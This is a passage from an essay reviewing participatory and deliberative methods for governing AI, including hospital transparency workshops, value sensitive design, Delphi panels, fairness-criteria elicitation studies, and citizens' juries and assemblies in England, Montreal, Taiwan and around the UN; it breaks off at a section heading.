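The Geneva panel was broader than those in some comparable studies. *Meaningful Transparency for Clinicians* (Schor, Kallina and colleagues, 2024) involved gynaecologists, and *Operationalizing AI Ethics in Medicine* (2025), a workshop study on stroke care, drew its participants from the staff of the project developing the AI system. But only six of the 31 people in Geneva were patients, carers or parents, although patients make up most of the people clinical AI affects. All the participants had volunteered, so they were probably more curious about AI than most people.

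The imbalance could matter even for the clearest result, that 84% called human review essential, because the four people who did not might all have been patients or carers. Spagnolli and colleagues found that having a person oversee the device ranked second of 24 needs overall, third among IT workers and only twelfth among patients. Patients gave higher scores to data protection, proof that the device works reliably and information about which kinds of patients the tests had left out.

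This comparison also has weaknesses. Each respondent rated only two needs, so each patient average rests on about 19 answers, and the patients came from an online panel with an average age of 26. They also rated whether they wanted to know that someone oversees the device, not whether they wanted a right to demand a review. Still, the result justifies a separate session for patients, who may hesitate to contradict a doctor in a mixed group. Having participants write down ideas before the discussion and sort cards individually reduces this pressure somewhat, but the small groups in the last workshop had to agree on a joint score.

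All these results are also based on what participants said they would want. A doctor may insist on seeing a model's confidence and then ignore it on a busy night. The workshops therefore show that participants find certain features acceptable, but not that the features work. To test that, Bjelogrlic and colleagues propose adding the accepted features to AI tools already in use at the hospital and measuring whether staff rely on the tools more appropriately.

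In the questionnaires on trust, six of 29 respondents reported low trust in clinical AI before the workshops, and two of 22 did afterwards. The researchers did not match individuals across the two surveys, so people with low trust may not have answered the second one.

### Value sensitive design

The Geneva team took much of its logic from value sensitive design, an approach dating from the 1990s. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe three kinds of investigation, which designers should repeat and combine. Conceptual investigations identify the people a technology affects and define the values at stake. Empirical investigations study how people understand those values, rank them and act on them. Technical investigations either examine how a design supports or hinders the values or produce a design that supports them better.

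In an early project on web browsers, for example, researchers broke the value of informed consent down into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They checked two browsers against these criteria and found that in 1999, as in 1995, both accepted all cookies, the small files websites use to recognise visitors, by default and without telling the user. The researchers then redesigned a browser to show cookies as they arrived. After testing the new design, they added a further criterion, minimal distraction, because people who are constantly asked for consent start to agree without thinking.

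The approach also covers indirect stakeholders, people who are affected by a system but never use it. According to Friedman and colleagues, designers of electronic medical records had often thought about doctors, hospitals and insurers but too little about patients' privacy.

Value sensitive design usually starts by asking which values matter. The Geneva project began with transparency already chosen. This made it easier to reach concrete features in six hours, but left less room for participants to argue that another value mattered more. Its rating scale had a similar limit, because a person who would refuse AI triage however transparent it was could only answer 10.

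The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits has raised a more basic objection: asking stakeholders what they value does not separate moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims", as *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) quotes her. She wants designers to adopt an explicit ethical theory. The environmental indicators in Geneva illustrate the problem. Only one participant in 25 called them essential, but much of the environmental harm from AI falls on people who did not take part, and their interests still matter even though hospital staff and patients have more pressing concerns.

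Defenders reply that moral philosophers disagree too, so a designer who picks one theory only shifts the dispute to which theory is right. Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, report that the founders left the choice open for this reason. An organiser can accommodate both sides by announcing in advance which requirements participants cannot vote to remove, such as legal duties and protections for people who are absent.

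Researchers often stop before completing the method. Of the 37 AI studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, 21 carried out all three kinds of investigation and only one reported repeating any of them. Researchers seldom explained how they had translated values into design requirements. Long, Novak and Walsh (2025), in *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, looked for elements of the approach in health care and found nine suitable studies, two of which reached a prototype. The Geneva project's main contribution is to document step by step how values were translated into requirements, although it too ended before anyone had built the features.

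### The Delphi method

A hospital could also have surveyed experts by questionnaire, using the Delphi method. The method originated in the US military in the 1950s as a way to collect expert opinion without letting the strongest personalities dominate. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi* explains that panel members answer a first set of questions anonymously. The organisers then send back a summary of the answers with new questions based on them, and repeat this until the panel reaches consensus. *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings* used a common variant in which the researchers draft the first list and the panel refines it.

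Consensus has no standard definition, so organisers need to choose one before they start. *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* required 80% agreement. Its final panel had 27 members, two of them patient representatives, and 55 of 63 items passed. A proposal to publish information about the databases and statistical methods behind an AI system did not pass. The choice of threshold can greatly change which items are kept. In Geneva, keeping only the indicators that at least 80% of participants called essential would have left just human review.

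Anonymity in a Delphi study lets a junior nurse disagree with the head of surgery, and a panel that never meets can span several countries. But a patient who fills in a questionnaire cannot ask a lawyer what a term means, or describe an experience that changes a developer's mind. Delphi therefore suits questions on which specialists hold most of the knowledge, while workshops are better when lay people and specialists need to learn from each other. An organiser can combine the two methods by letting groups discuss each solution and then collecting individual, anonymous scores.

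### When to run a small series of workshops

A small series of workshops suits an organisation that is about to buy, build or change a particular system, can reach the people it affects and has the authority to act on what they ask for. Six hours with about 25 people takes some 150 hours of participants' time, plus the analysis. The workshops produce a draft list of requirements and, more usefully, the reasons people gave for them. Long and colleagues describe a Danish project that fits this pattern well. It brought together 41 people, including people with dementia, their relatives and AI specialists, to work out how an app that tracks the location of people with dementia should handle conflicts between safety and privacy.

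The method cannot show how common a view is among all patients; that requires a survey. It also does not give 30 volunteers a mandate to set a rule for a whole country. If every question assumes that a system will exist, the method is a poor way to decide whether it should.

Bjelogrlic and colleagues advise other organisers to base later workshops on the results of the first. For example, if most of the sticky notes are about fairness, they suggest adding a workshop on audits. A bank could keep the open start, the card-sort and the vote on solutions, and replace the clinical scenarios with ones about advertising a loan, setting a credit limit and refusing an application. It should also give borrowers and rejected applicants most of the seats, and let them add their own cards before the sorting starts.

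## Asking affected people what counts as fair

Fairness criteria often exclude one another, as the loan example showed, so people who define fairness usually have to give something up. Most transparency requirements are compatible; a hospital can offer human review and also document its training data. Organisers elicit people's choice of fairness criteria in three main ways: they ask people to choose among ready-made metrics, infer a rule from their judgments of pairs of cases, or help them write their own criteria.

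A fairness metric, such as statistical parity or equal opportunity, is a formula that compares how a system treats different people. When organisers offer a list of metrics, participants pick one, name the groups to compare, and set a threshold for the gap they would tolerate. A developer can compute the result immediately, but the list may not include a metric that matches what participants mean by fair. *I think this is fair* (2025) found that people without AI expertise could make these choices but wanted to customise the metrics. Their thresholds were strict and varied from person to person.

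Participants need no technical vocabulary to compare two cases, such as two loan applicants, and say which should come first. After several dozen answers, software estimates how much weight each person gives to income, age or need. The method assumes that people would give the same answers a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking online participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Thirty people took part in one study and 82 in another. They saw the same six pairs repeatedly, in shuffled order, in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

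On easy pairs in the larger study, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, people gave a different answer from their usual one 10 to 18% of the time on average across the two studies, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Definitions of fairness tend to give different answers in such difficult cases. Boerstler and colleagues studied individuals and did not test whether the changes cancel out across a large group. An organiser who relies on one person's inferred rule should repeat some pairs on another day and ask that person to check the rule.

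### WeBuildAI: models that vote

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, used the pairwise method to build a complete allocation system with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipient of each donation, often for convenience, and 20% of recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas might have meant longer drives, so the non-profit had to decide how much farther volunteers should drive to make the distribution more equitable.

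Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations each built a model of their own views. They first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, given factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last delivery. Software then fitted a score for each possible recipient,

score = *b*₁ × travel time + *b*₂ × poverty rate + … ,

where the weights *b* were that participant's own. Participants could also write a scoring rule directly. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten preferred the model inferred from their answers and five preferred the rule they had written.

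For each donation, every model ranked all the eligible recipients, and the system combined the rankings by the Borda rule. With *m* recipients, a model gives *m* − 1 points to its first choice, *m* − 2 to its second, and so on, down to 0 for its last. If one model ranks three pantries A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with three points, while A gets two and C gets one. A human dispatcher would see the top twelve recipients and make the final choice.

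Participants gave the most voting power to the non-profit's staff, because staff knew the whole operation. On average they gave 46% to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. There were three staff models and eight from recipient organisations, so each staff member's model had about five times the weight of a recipient organisation's. The people who ate the food had no models. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how the food reached them and that the non-profit had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations took part as their proxies.

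The researchers ran the finished system on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which is 0 when every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets everything, fell from 68 under human dispatchers to 42. Donations went to poorer areas, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. But the simulation applied only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, so the reduction in distance might be smaller in practice. Choosing recipients at random spread the donations more evenly, with an index of 32. The comparison shows that an algorithm could improve on the dispatchers' choices. To show that participation caused the improvement, the researchers would have needed a second algorithm designed without participation.

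*WeBuildAI* reports from its interviews that all participants saw the algorithm and the organisation as fairer because several groups had taken part. But one volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and income. The choice of method also changed what one staff member appeared to consider fair. She favoured travel time when she judged pairs, a task that reminded her of daily operations, but poverty and income when she wrote a rule.

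Later research suggests that people may not arrive with a fixed rule for software to find. A practitioner interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) described participants who at first cared only about resources near them. As they compared pairs, they began to wonder whether they should also consider poverty, because other people might.

Alexandros Psomas, one of the WeBuildAI researchers, later helped build a food-matching system that went into use in Indiana in April 2024. In *Automating Food Drop*, Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma (2024) define fairness by a formula under which people served by different food banks should receive similar amounts of food per person. The system compares the food bank nearest the driver's starting point with the one nearest the destination, and picks whichever has so far received less food per person served. This is easier to run and explain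 than a vote among models, but it doesn't let participants weigh distance against need. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests voting by the Borda rule for AI systems assembled from many contributors' models, but doesn't put it into practice.

### Eighteen people write their own criteria

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) did not limit participants to choosing from a menu. They recruited 18 people without AI training and showed them a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The model used 20 features from a German dataset of 1,000 applicants, including savings, job, age, gender and whether the applicant had a telephone. The researchers worked with each person individually for about 95 minutes.

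The researchers first explained the features, how much each influenced the model, and which ones the law protects. They asked participants what fairness meant to them, then showed them cards explaining eight existing metrics. Participants then turned their ideas into criteria with an interactive tool. The tool let them apply a metric to any feature, join metrics with "and" or "or", build a new formula from menus, or set rules for how the model uses its data. When the tool could not express an idea, participants described or sketched it and a researcher programmed it on the spot. Finally, participants set thresholds and saw whether the model passed.

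The 18 participants produced 47 criteria. Many people appear in more than one row of the table.

| How participants made the criterion | Criteria | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied one existing metric | 15 | 8 | Among people with good credit, unskilled workers are as likely as others to get a good rating |
| Combined existing metrics | 8 | 6 | Changing an applicant's gender never changes the rating, and men and women get good ratings equally often |
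| Wrote a new outcome metric | 6 | 5 | Among people with bad credit and short loans, foreign and other workers are equally likely to get a good rating |
| Set rules for the process | 18 | 12 | The developer leaves gender, foreign worker status and telephone out of the training data |

Luo and colleagues count the 32 criteria in the last three rows as self-defined. That is accurate in the sense that one metric from the cards was not enough, but it overstates how much people invented. Eight of the 32 only combined metrics from the cards. Three of the six new outcome metrics used a measure that experts already use, the false negative rate, which is the share of creditworthy people whom the model rates as bad credit risks. It was not on the cards, so the participants had worked it out themselves.

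Participants departed further from expert practice when choosing whom to protect. Thirteen of the 18 looked beyond legally protected characteristics to groups such as unskilled workers or applicants with more than two dependants. When participants applied a single existing metric, only two of the 15 criteria concerned a legally protected characteristic. One participant protected people over 65 as well as those under 25, although tests of credit models typically protect only the young. Thirteen participants reasoned from the position of others who might face bias, and five from their own disadvantages, including an immigrant who blamed an earlier rejection on being an immigrant.

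Twelve participants set criteria for how the model reaches its decisions, and eight of them also set criteria for outcomes. Nine participants thought the model should not receive certain features at all, and eight would allow some features if they had little or no influence. An audit that compares only approval rates would miss these objections. However, the tool represented "process" almost entirely as the choice and weighting of data. It gave participants no option to ask for a human to hear appeals, the safeguard that mattered most in Geneva.

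Most thresholds were between 0 and 20%. Two participants objected to using a single cut-off, and one of them wanted a middle category of "partially fair". Participants averaged 89 out of 100 on a quiz about fairness concepts afterwards, so people without AI training seem able to use the method. But the researchers recruited an educated group through a university. Eleven participants had a master's degree, and 12 had already had a loan approved. A bank would need to repeat the exercise with people it had refused loans.

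The study also doesn't reconcile the individual criteria with each other. Some of the 47 would require a bank to remove gender from its data, while others would require gender data to compare men and women. The bank could keep the gender data for testing and withhold it from the model, but many other conflicts have no such solution.

### From a sentence to a measurement

One participant told Luo and colleagues that for two identical people "there shouldn't be any prediction difference if it's just based on gender". To measure this, a developer can run the model twice for each applicant, once with the gender set to female and once to male, and leave everything else unchanged. The criterion is

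(number of applicants whose rating stays the same) ÷ (number of applicants) = 1.

The participant then added a second condition, statistical parity, and required the model to meet both:

share of women with a good rating = share of men with a good rating.

Suppose a model ignores gender and gives a good rating to everyone who has held the same job for five years, which is true of 60 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women. Changing an applicant's gender alters no ratings, so the model meets the first condition. It fails the second because the shares of men and women with good ratings differ by 20 percentage points. The model is therefore fair by the participant's original sentence but not by the finished criterion. Adding the second condition makes sense given that the same participant also feared that historical bias against women might be built into the system.

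These conditions lose some of the participant's meaning. "Identical" now means identical in the 19 other features. If a woman changed jobs because an employer pushed her out during pregnancy, the data show only a short employment record, and under the first condition she counts as identical to a man who changed jobs by choice. The second condition can detect a gap between men and women, but not whether past discrimination caused it. The word "any" may also lose its meaning. The participant wanted a threshold of zero but admitted that this was unlikely in practice. If the bank accepted any deviation below 5%, the model could rate nine of the 200 applicants differently solely because of their gender and still count as fair.

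The researchers scored rules about process by the percentage that the model followed, so the score doesn't reflect which rules were broken. A model that breaks one of six rules deviates by 17% and stays within a 20% threshold, even if the broken rule is the one against using gender.

Organisers can limit such losses by keeping the original sentence beside the formula and showing the participant cases that satisfy the formula. If the participant objects to any of these cases, the formula needs revision. The bank should also mark any rule that an average must not override.

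### When lenders and borrowers want different things

Kiva, a US non-profit, runs a website where people lend small sums, usually $25, to borrowers around the world. Its software recommends loans to lenders, which affects which borrowers get money. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions among nine Kiva employees from five departments about how to tell whether these recommendations are fair. The employees met in three groups, each for two one-hour sessions. They spoke for the lenders, borrowers and local lending partners they knew from their work, none of whom took part. The researchers attribute this to privacy rules that kept lenders' details from them, and to the logistical, linguistic and ethical difficulty of reaching borrowers in dozens of countries.

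Organisational justice, a concept from workplace research, divides fairness into how respectfully people are treated, how decisions are made and who gets what. Interests diverged on all three. A clear photograph of a smiling borrower helps lenders feel a connection, but it disadvantages borrowers without one. Recommending loans like those a lender has already funded may keep that lender on the site, which brings in more money for borrowers as a whole, but it favours some borrowers over others. One Kiva employee proposed rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another asked how far Kiva should "play God" by deciding for lenders which loans matter most.

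The organisers drew out these conflicts by asking which change would be the biggest win for lenders and the biggest liability for borrowers, and then the reverse. Each group agreed on three indicators. The most popular were lender conversion (how many people become regular lenders) and the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or were nearly funded. No group could combine its indicators into an overall verdict, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. One employee suggested, as a compromise, letting lenders choose between Kiva's recommendations and their own search.

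The workshops therefore did not settle the conflict. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues plan to display the indicators on a dashboard to prompt discussion among staff. Unlike a vote among models, this does not reduce incompatible interests to one score. But it leaves the decision with employees, and the choice of lender conversion as an indicator shows why that is risky. Employees argued that returning lenders help future borrowers, which may be true, but conversion could rise while the same kinds of borrower went unfunded. A dashboard would need to show funding rates for different groups of borrowers alongside conversion. Kiva would also have to specify how large a gap between groups requires action and who must act, preferably after asking borrowers.

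### Can participants reject the system?

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, object that asking people for their preferences gives them a say only over options someone else has fixed. Their example is school assignment in San Francisco, where from 2011 families ranked the schools they wanted and an algorithm followed those rankings as far as places allowed. The district hoped for more diverse classrooms and more equal access, but by 2018 it had seen so little progress on either that its board voted to redesign the system.

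Every family could rank all 72 elementary schools, but a family without a car could not use a distant school that had no bus. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in its own neighbourhoods, but the form had no space for that request. Parents also based their preferences partly on the opinions of their social circle, and advantaged white parents favoured a small set of schools. Even if every child had received their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated. Methods that satisfy preferences take as given both the available schools and parents' reasons for ranking them as they do.

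The objection applies to all three ways of asking people what counts as fair. Someone who judges pairs of loan applicants cannot say that the bank should lend to both, or that no algorithm should rank them. Luo's participants had more freedom, and could set criteria so strict that the model failed. That would be a veto only if the bank had promised not to use a failed model, and the study involved no such promise.

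The best reply is that somebody has to make these decisions anyway, such as where to send a van full of food today. Rejecting the algorithm would have left the decisions at 412 Food Rescue to dispatchers whose habits already favoured a few recipients, and nobody had consulted the recipients about those habits either. A limited set of options lets people see the trade-offs and lets outsiders check whether the organisation followed the result. Robertson and Salehi accept part of this. They think preferences can be useful where participants have fairly equal power and resources, and cite WeBuildAI in support. They also suggest ways to widen the choice, such as letting families weigh the factors that the algorithm uses and discuss which factors it should include.

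This reply justifies asking people how to settle a trade-off once a separate, open process has decided whether to have the system, but it does not justify treating their answers as consent to the system. The objection is strongest when the organiser could still cancel the project but never asks people whether it should. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI projects, notes that consultation can lead to the conclusion that a system or feature should not exist. People who are only asked to choose from a list of metrics cannot give that answer.

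Participants also need to know what they would be refusing. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) describes workshops at a small business centre that introduced an AI tool for writing business plans. The researchers deliberately played down the AI when they presented the workshops, and later acknowledged that this may have made informed refusal harder. A bank should tell participants at the start that an algorithm would score applicants, and ask whether it should do so before asking how. Each pair of cases should also include an option to reject both and give a reason. The bank can then report the number of people who chose that option with the fairness criteria, instead of discarding their answers as missing data.

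## Citizens' juries and assemblies

Citizens' juries and assemblies give participants time to hear from a rejected borrower, question the bank's engineers and argue with people who disagree, none of which they can do when they only compare pairs of loan applicants. Organisers choose members by lot, present evidence from several sides and ask for recommendations after days of discussion. The Jefferson Center, an American non-profit, developed the jury in the 1970s. An assembly works in much the same way, with more people and usually more meetings. By October 2023 the OECD had recorded 733 exercises of this general kind, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*.

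### From the question to the public response

Suppose a financial regulator wants to know what "transparent lending" should require of banks. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* advises starting with a neutral question in plain language. The regulator could ask, "What should a bank have to tell applicants about its decisions?", which leaves assembly members free to say that some systems are too opaque to use. "How can AI make lending more transparent?" would not be neutral, because it assumes that banks should use AI. Before the first meeting, the regulator publicly commits to responding to the recommendations and hires a separate organisation to run the process.

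That organisation sends 2,000 to 30,000 invitations and draws the members by lot. Meanwhile, experts with differing views prepare 50 to 200 pages of background material and a list of speakers, who each get equal time. Members can call further witnesses if they think a view is missing.

Facilitators alternate between small private groups and sessions of the whole assembly, and make sure that everyone gets to speak. Members then draft recommendations, vote on them and have the final say over the wording. It is sensible to announce the required majority beforehand, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result.

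The last step is the commissioner's public response. In Ireland, recommendations go to a dedicated parliamentary committee, according to the Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies*. The government may reject them but has to say why, and it sets a timetable for those it accepts.

The Institute for Government calculated averages from the OECD's records up to 2023. The British participation charity Involve gives typical ranges in *How much does a citizens' jury cost?* and *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?*

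| | Citizens' jury | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of members | 46 | 85 |
| Average number of meeting days | 5 | 9 |
| Average time from first to last meeting | 9 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Average cost, where organisers reported it | £83,932 | £758,094 |
| Involve's typical size | 12 to 30 | 50 to 250 |
| Involve's typical cost | £60,000 to £200,000 | £150,000 to £750,000 |

Published budgets can omit much of an assembly's cost. The city of Fort Collins, Colorado, paid $150,000 for its assembly, but New America's *Dollars for Democracy* puts the full value at close to half a million dollars once donations and volunteered staff time are included. Preparation also takes time, and in an OECD study Chwalisz found that half of the exercises with known preparation times needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting.

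### Two English juries on explanation and accuracy

In February 2019, juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. A health research centre and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, paid for the juries because the regulator was preparing guidance on the subject.

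Each jury had 18 members, who met for five days and received £500 plus expenses. The organisers recruited through advertisements, mostly on a job website, rather than random invitations. They picked 36 of the 451 applicants to match the population of England on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched the mix of prior views on automated decisions to a national survey. Some expert witnesses argued for a position and others gave a neutral account. A panel of three outsiders checked the materials for bias.

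On the third and fourth days the jurors considered four uses of AI. For each, they chose among three imaginary systems. System A followed explicit rules and could explain its reasoning fully, but it was less accurate than a human expert. System B matched the expert's accuracy and could show which factors mattered, though not how. System C was more accurate than the expert and gave no explanation.

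| Use of AI | Chose A (full explanation) | Chose B (partial) | Chose C (none, most accurate) | Thought an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Judging whether an offender will reoffend | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the medical cases, jurors reasoned that a correct diagnosis or a good match saves lives, and that patients seldom ask how a doctor reached a diagnosis. They saw less value in accuracy for recruitment because a job may have no single best candidate, and they thought an explanation would help rejected applicants do better next time. On reoffending, they worried about biased data and doubted that software could make such a judgment without human involvement. The recruitment result is the least secure, because Manchester's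 jurors split six to six between the systems while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose B.

The choice of witnesses may also explain the contrast between medicine and the other fields. In the medical scenarios, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a support worker for people who have had strokes. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from any rejected applicants or former defendants. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the votes. Holding two juries could not correct for it, since both heard the same witnesses.

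The question also relied on an assumed trade-off between explanation and accuracy. Sometimes a simple model is about as accurate as a complex one, so there is no trade-off. The organisers had set the accuracy figures to make the choice clear and did not claim that they represented real systems.

The regulator and the Alan Turing Institute drew on the juries for guidance that tells organisations to consider context when they explain AI decisions. Researchers have since put the same question to more people. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022, had participants use a slider to trade accuracy against explanation in several applications, and reached the conclusion in its title. Like the jurors, they were told that more accurate AI is often harder to explain. The 2019 systems are now dated, and today's language models will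 explain almost any decision on request, so a new jury would do better to ask what evidence should be required to show that an explanation is true.

### Principles written in Montreal

In a slightly earlier exercise in Canada, the public was invited to help write the principles themselves, whereas the English jurors interpreted an existing one. In November 2017 the Université de Montréal published a draft declaration on responsible AI with seven headings: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. During 2018 more than 500 citizens, specialists and representatives of interest groups discussed it, many of them in workshops based on near-future scenarios.

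The final Montreal Declaration, published in December 2018, has ten principles. Solidarity, diversity, prudence and sustainable development are new headings, while knowledge no longer has its own. The discussions coincided with a real change in the text, but a university team did the drafting, and comparing the two versions cannot show who caused each change. The workshops were also open to volunteers, so the declaration cannot claim to represent the population as it could if participants had been chosen by lottery.

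Each principle comes with more specific statements. Under one of them, decisions affecting a person's life, quality of life or reputation should be justifiable in language that the person understands. The statement does not specify how much accuracy a hospital should give up to meet this standard, and 31 of the 36 English jurors preferred a stroke system that could not have met it. Participants in open workshops can identify values that a list has left out. To decide what to do when two values conflict, they need a specific case and a choice that requires giving something up.

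### Taiwan's assembly and the law that followed

On 23 March 2024, 447 people in Taiwan met online for an afternoon to discuss how large platforms should use AI against false information, including deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). The organisers used deliberative polling, which compares participants' answers to a questionnaire before and after discussion. *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes how Stanford University software moderated 44 small groups, managing speaking time and encouraging quiet members to speak. The groups then put questions to eight experts.

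The ministry had sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of under 1%. It balanced the final group by gender, age and region, but 88% had a college education or higher and 93% needed a computer or the internet for their work. Nobody from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part. But Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, later answered "Not at all" when asked in an interview whether some groups had been hard to bring in (archive.tw, 2025).

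After the discussion, support for heavy fines on platforms whose misuse of AI harms the integrity of information fell by 4.4 percentage points to 85.5%. Support for suspending offending AI systems until they pass a review fell by 6.9 points to 83.5%. Participants also scored higher on factual questions and found the subject more complex than they had expected. One of the main topics was whether to rely on self-regulation by platforms or on government supervision. Participants did not have to choose between the two in the questionnaire, and 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility while 86.2% agreed that the government should.

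Tang credits the assembly with two laws, one on digital signatures in May 2024 and one against fraud that July. The anti-fraud law turns ideas about honesty and accountability into specific duties. According to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, large platforms must verify who places and pays for an advertisement, and must have advertisers disclose any deepfake of a person. Once the authorities report a suspected scam, the platform has 24 hours to remove or block it. A platform that doesn't may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser. In May 2025 the ministry issued the first fine, NT$1 million (about US$33,000), to Meta for two Facebook advertisements that did not identify the advertiser and funder.

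But work on the anti-fraud law began before the assembly met. On 22 March, the day before the meeting, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that the interior ministry was drafting the law and planned to submit it to the legislature in late April. A securities law already limited some of the advertisements platforms could carry, and in 2023 the police were preparing to enforce it (Taipei Times, 2023).

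The assembly may still have helped the ministry win support for the bill. In April the ministry took the assembly's results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and presented the bill's advertising rules as in line with public expectations. In the interview, Tang stressed that the bill passed although no party held a majority of seats. Evidence of broad support could have helped it pass. To show that the assembly shaped the law's content, the ministry would need to publish the draft as it stood on 22 March and identify the clauses that changed afterwards.

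Tang also overstated the law's effect in August 2025, saying that deepfake advertisements had essentially disappeared from Taiwan. A month later, the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Used in Celebrity Scam Ads in Taiwan* (2025) recorded a scam that used a celebrity's cloned face and voice, and in 2026 the ministry was still pressing platforms to improve their controls.

### Attaching citizens to the UN dialogue

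The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. Campaigners launched the Citizens' Track on AI there, a proposal to connect public deliberation to such meetings. Local groups would hold community assemblies, and international bodies would set up ways for officials to hear the results and engage with them. Davies calls these "docking points" in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*.

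The campaigners can cite many earlier exercises. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* (2026) introduces a collection of more than 80 participatory and deliberative exercises on AI from the previous five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. Many of the participants will have done something much less demanding than sitting on a jury for five days.

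The proposal has no formal role in the Dialogue so far, although the white paper was launched at an official side event. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs identified afterwards: the promise of AI for development, divides between countries, human rights, and cooperation among governments and other stakeholders. Citizens' assemblies were not among them, and a government can support cooperation with stakeholders by inviting companies and campaign groups, without selecting any citizens by lot.

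In September 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI had an interim secretariat and was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Its organisers had also sent the UN their recommendations for the next Dialogue, which will take place in New York in May 2027.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published the same month by the political scientist Landemore with Tang (2026), makes a more ambitious proposal for a global citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. They argue that companies and countries might accept a slowdown if each could trust the others to keep to it. That trust would require verification and a witness whom all sides find credible, and evaluators hired by the companies cannot reassure a rival government. An assembly independent of companies and governments could judge what risks are acceptable, but it would still depend on technical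 inspectors to detect cheating.

### Can the organiser decide the verdict?

The main advantage of a jury is that its members have to consider what they would give up to get what they ask for. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, but the doctors were not asked what they would give up for it. Participants in the Geneva hospital workshops were likewise told to ignore feasibility when they ranked transparency indicators. When the English jurors had to accept more wrong diagnoses in exchange for an explanation, most gave up the explanation.

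Critics respond that whoever writes the question has already decided which drawbacks matter. The English exercise partly supports them, since its jurors could choose between explanation and accuracy but could not demand both. An outside panel had checked the materials for bias but did not remove the assumption that jurors had to choose. Such a panel should therefore include people who object to the premise, and members should be able to reject the question and say why.

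Experts can also steer a jury through their choice of facts, especially if it meets for only an afternoon. More time helps, as does letting jurors choose some of the witnesses. But jurors are not always easy to lead. In 2016 a jury in South Australia considered a proposed nuclear waste facility. Many people thought the process was biased in the proposal's favour, yet most of the jurors rejected it. The suspicion of bias still did damage, and *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* notes that no citizens' jury has met in the state since.

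### People with most at stake

A small affected group will be a minority on a jury that mirrors the population, however well it is run. DemocracyNext still opposes filling places outside the lottery, because people selected separately may feel they are there only to speak for a group. It recommends sending more invitations to neighbourhoods and communities that rarely respond, then drawing the final members at random.

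That works for groups whose members tend to refuse invitations, but it does little for a group as small as recent immigrants, because even a perfectly balanced jury would probably include none of them. When a group faces serious harm, the case for reserving places is stronger than the worry about how its members will feel. Some organisers go further, as in the European pilot assembly made up entirely of people who face housing insecurity. Taiwan's organisers reserved 12 of their 44 groups for people who work in digital industries, but none for victims of online scams.

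A regulator that wants to keep its jury randomly selected could first convene a separate panel of affected borrowers. The panel would give evidence to the jury and comment on its draft, and the regulator would publish any disagreement between them. This gives the borrowers a collective voice, but the jury can still decide against them, so it should not vote on their basic legal rights.

### If the commissioner ignores the result

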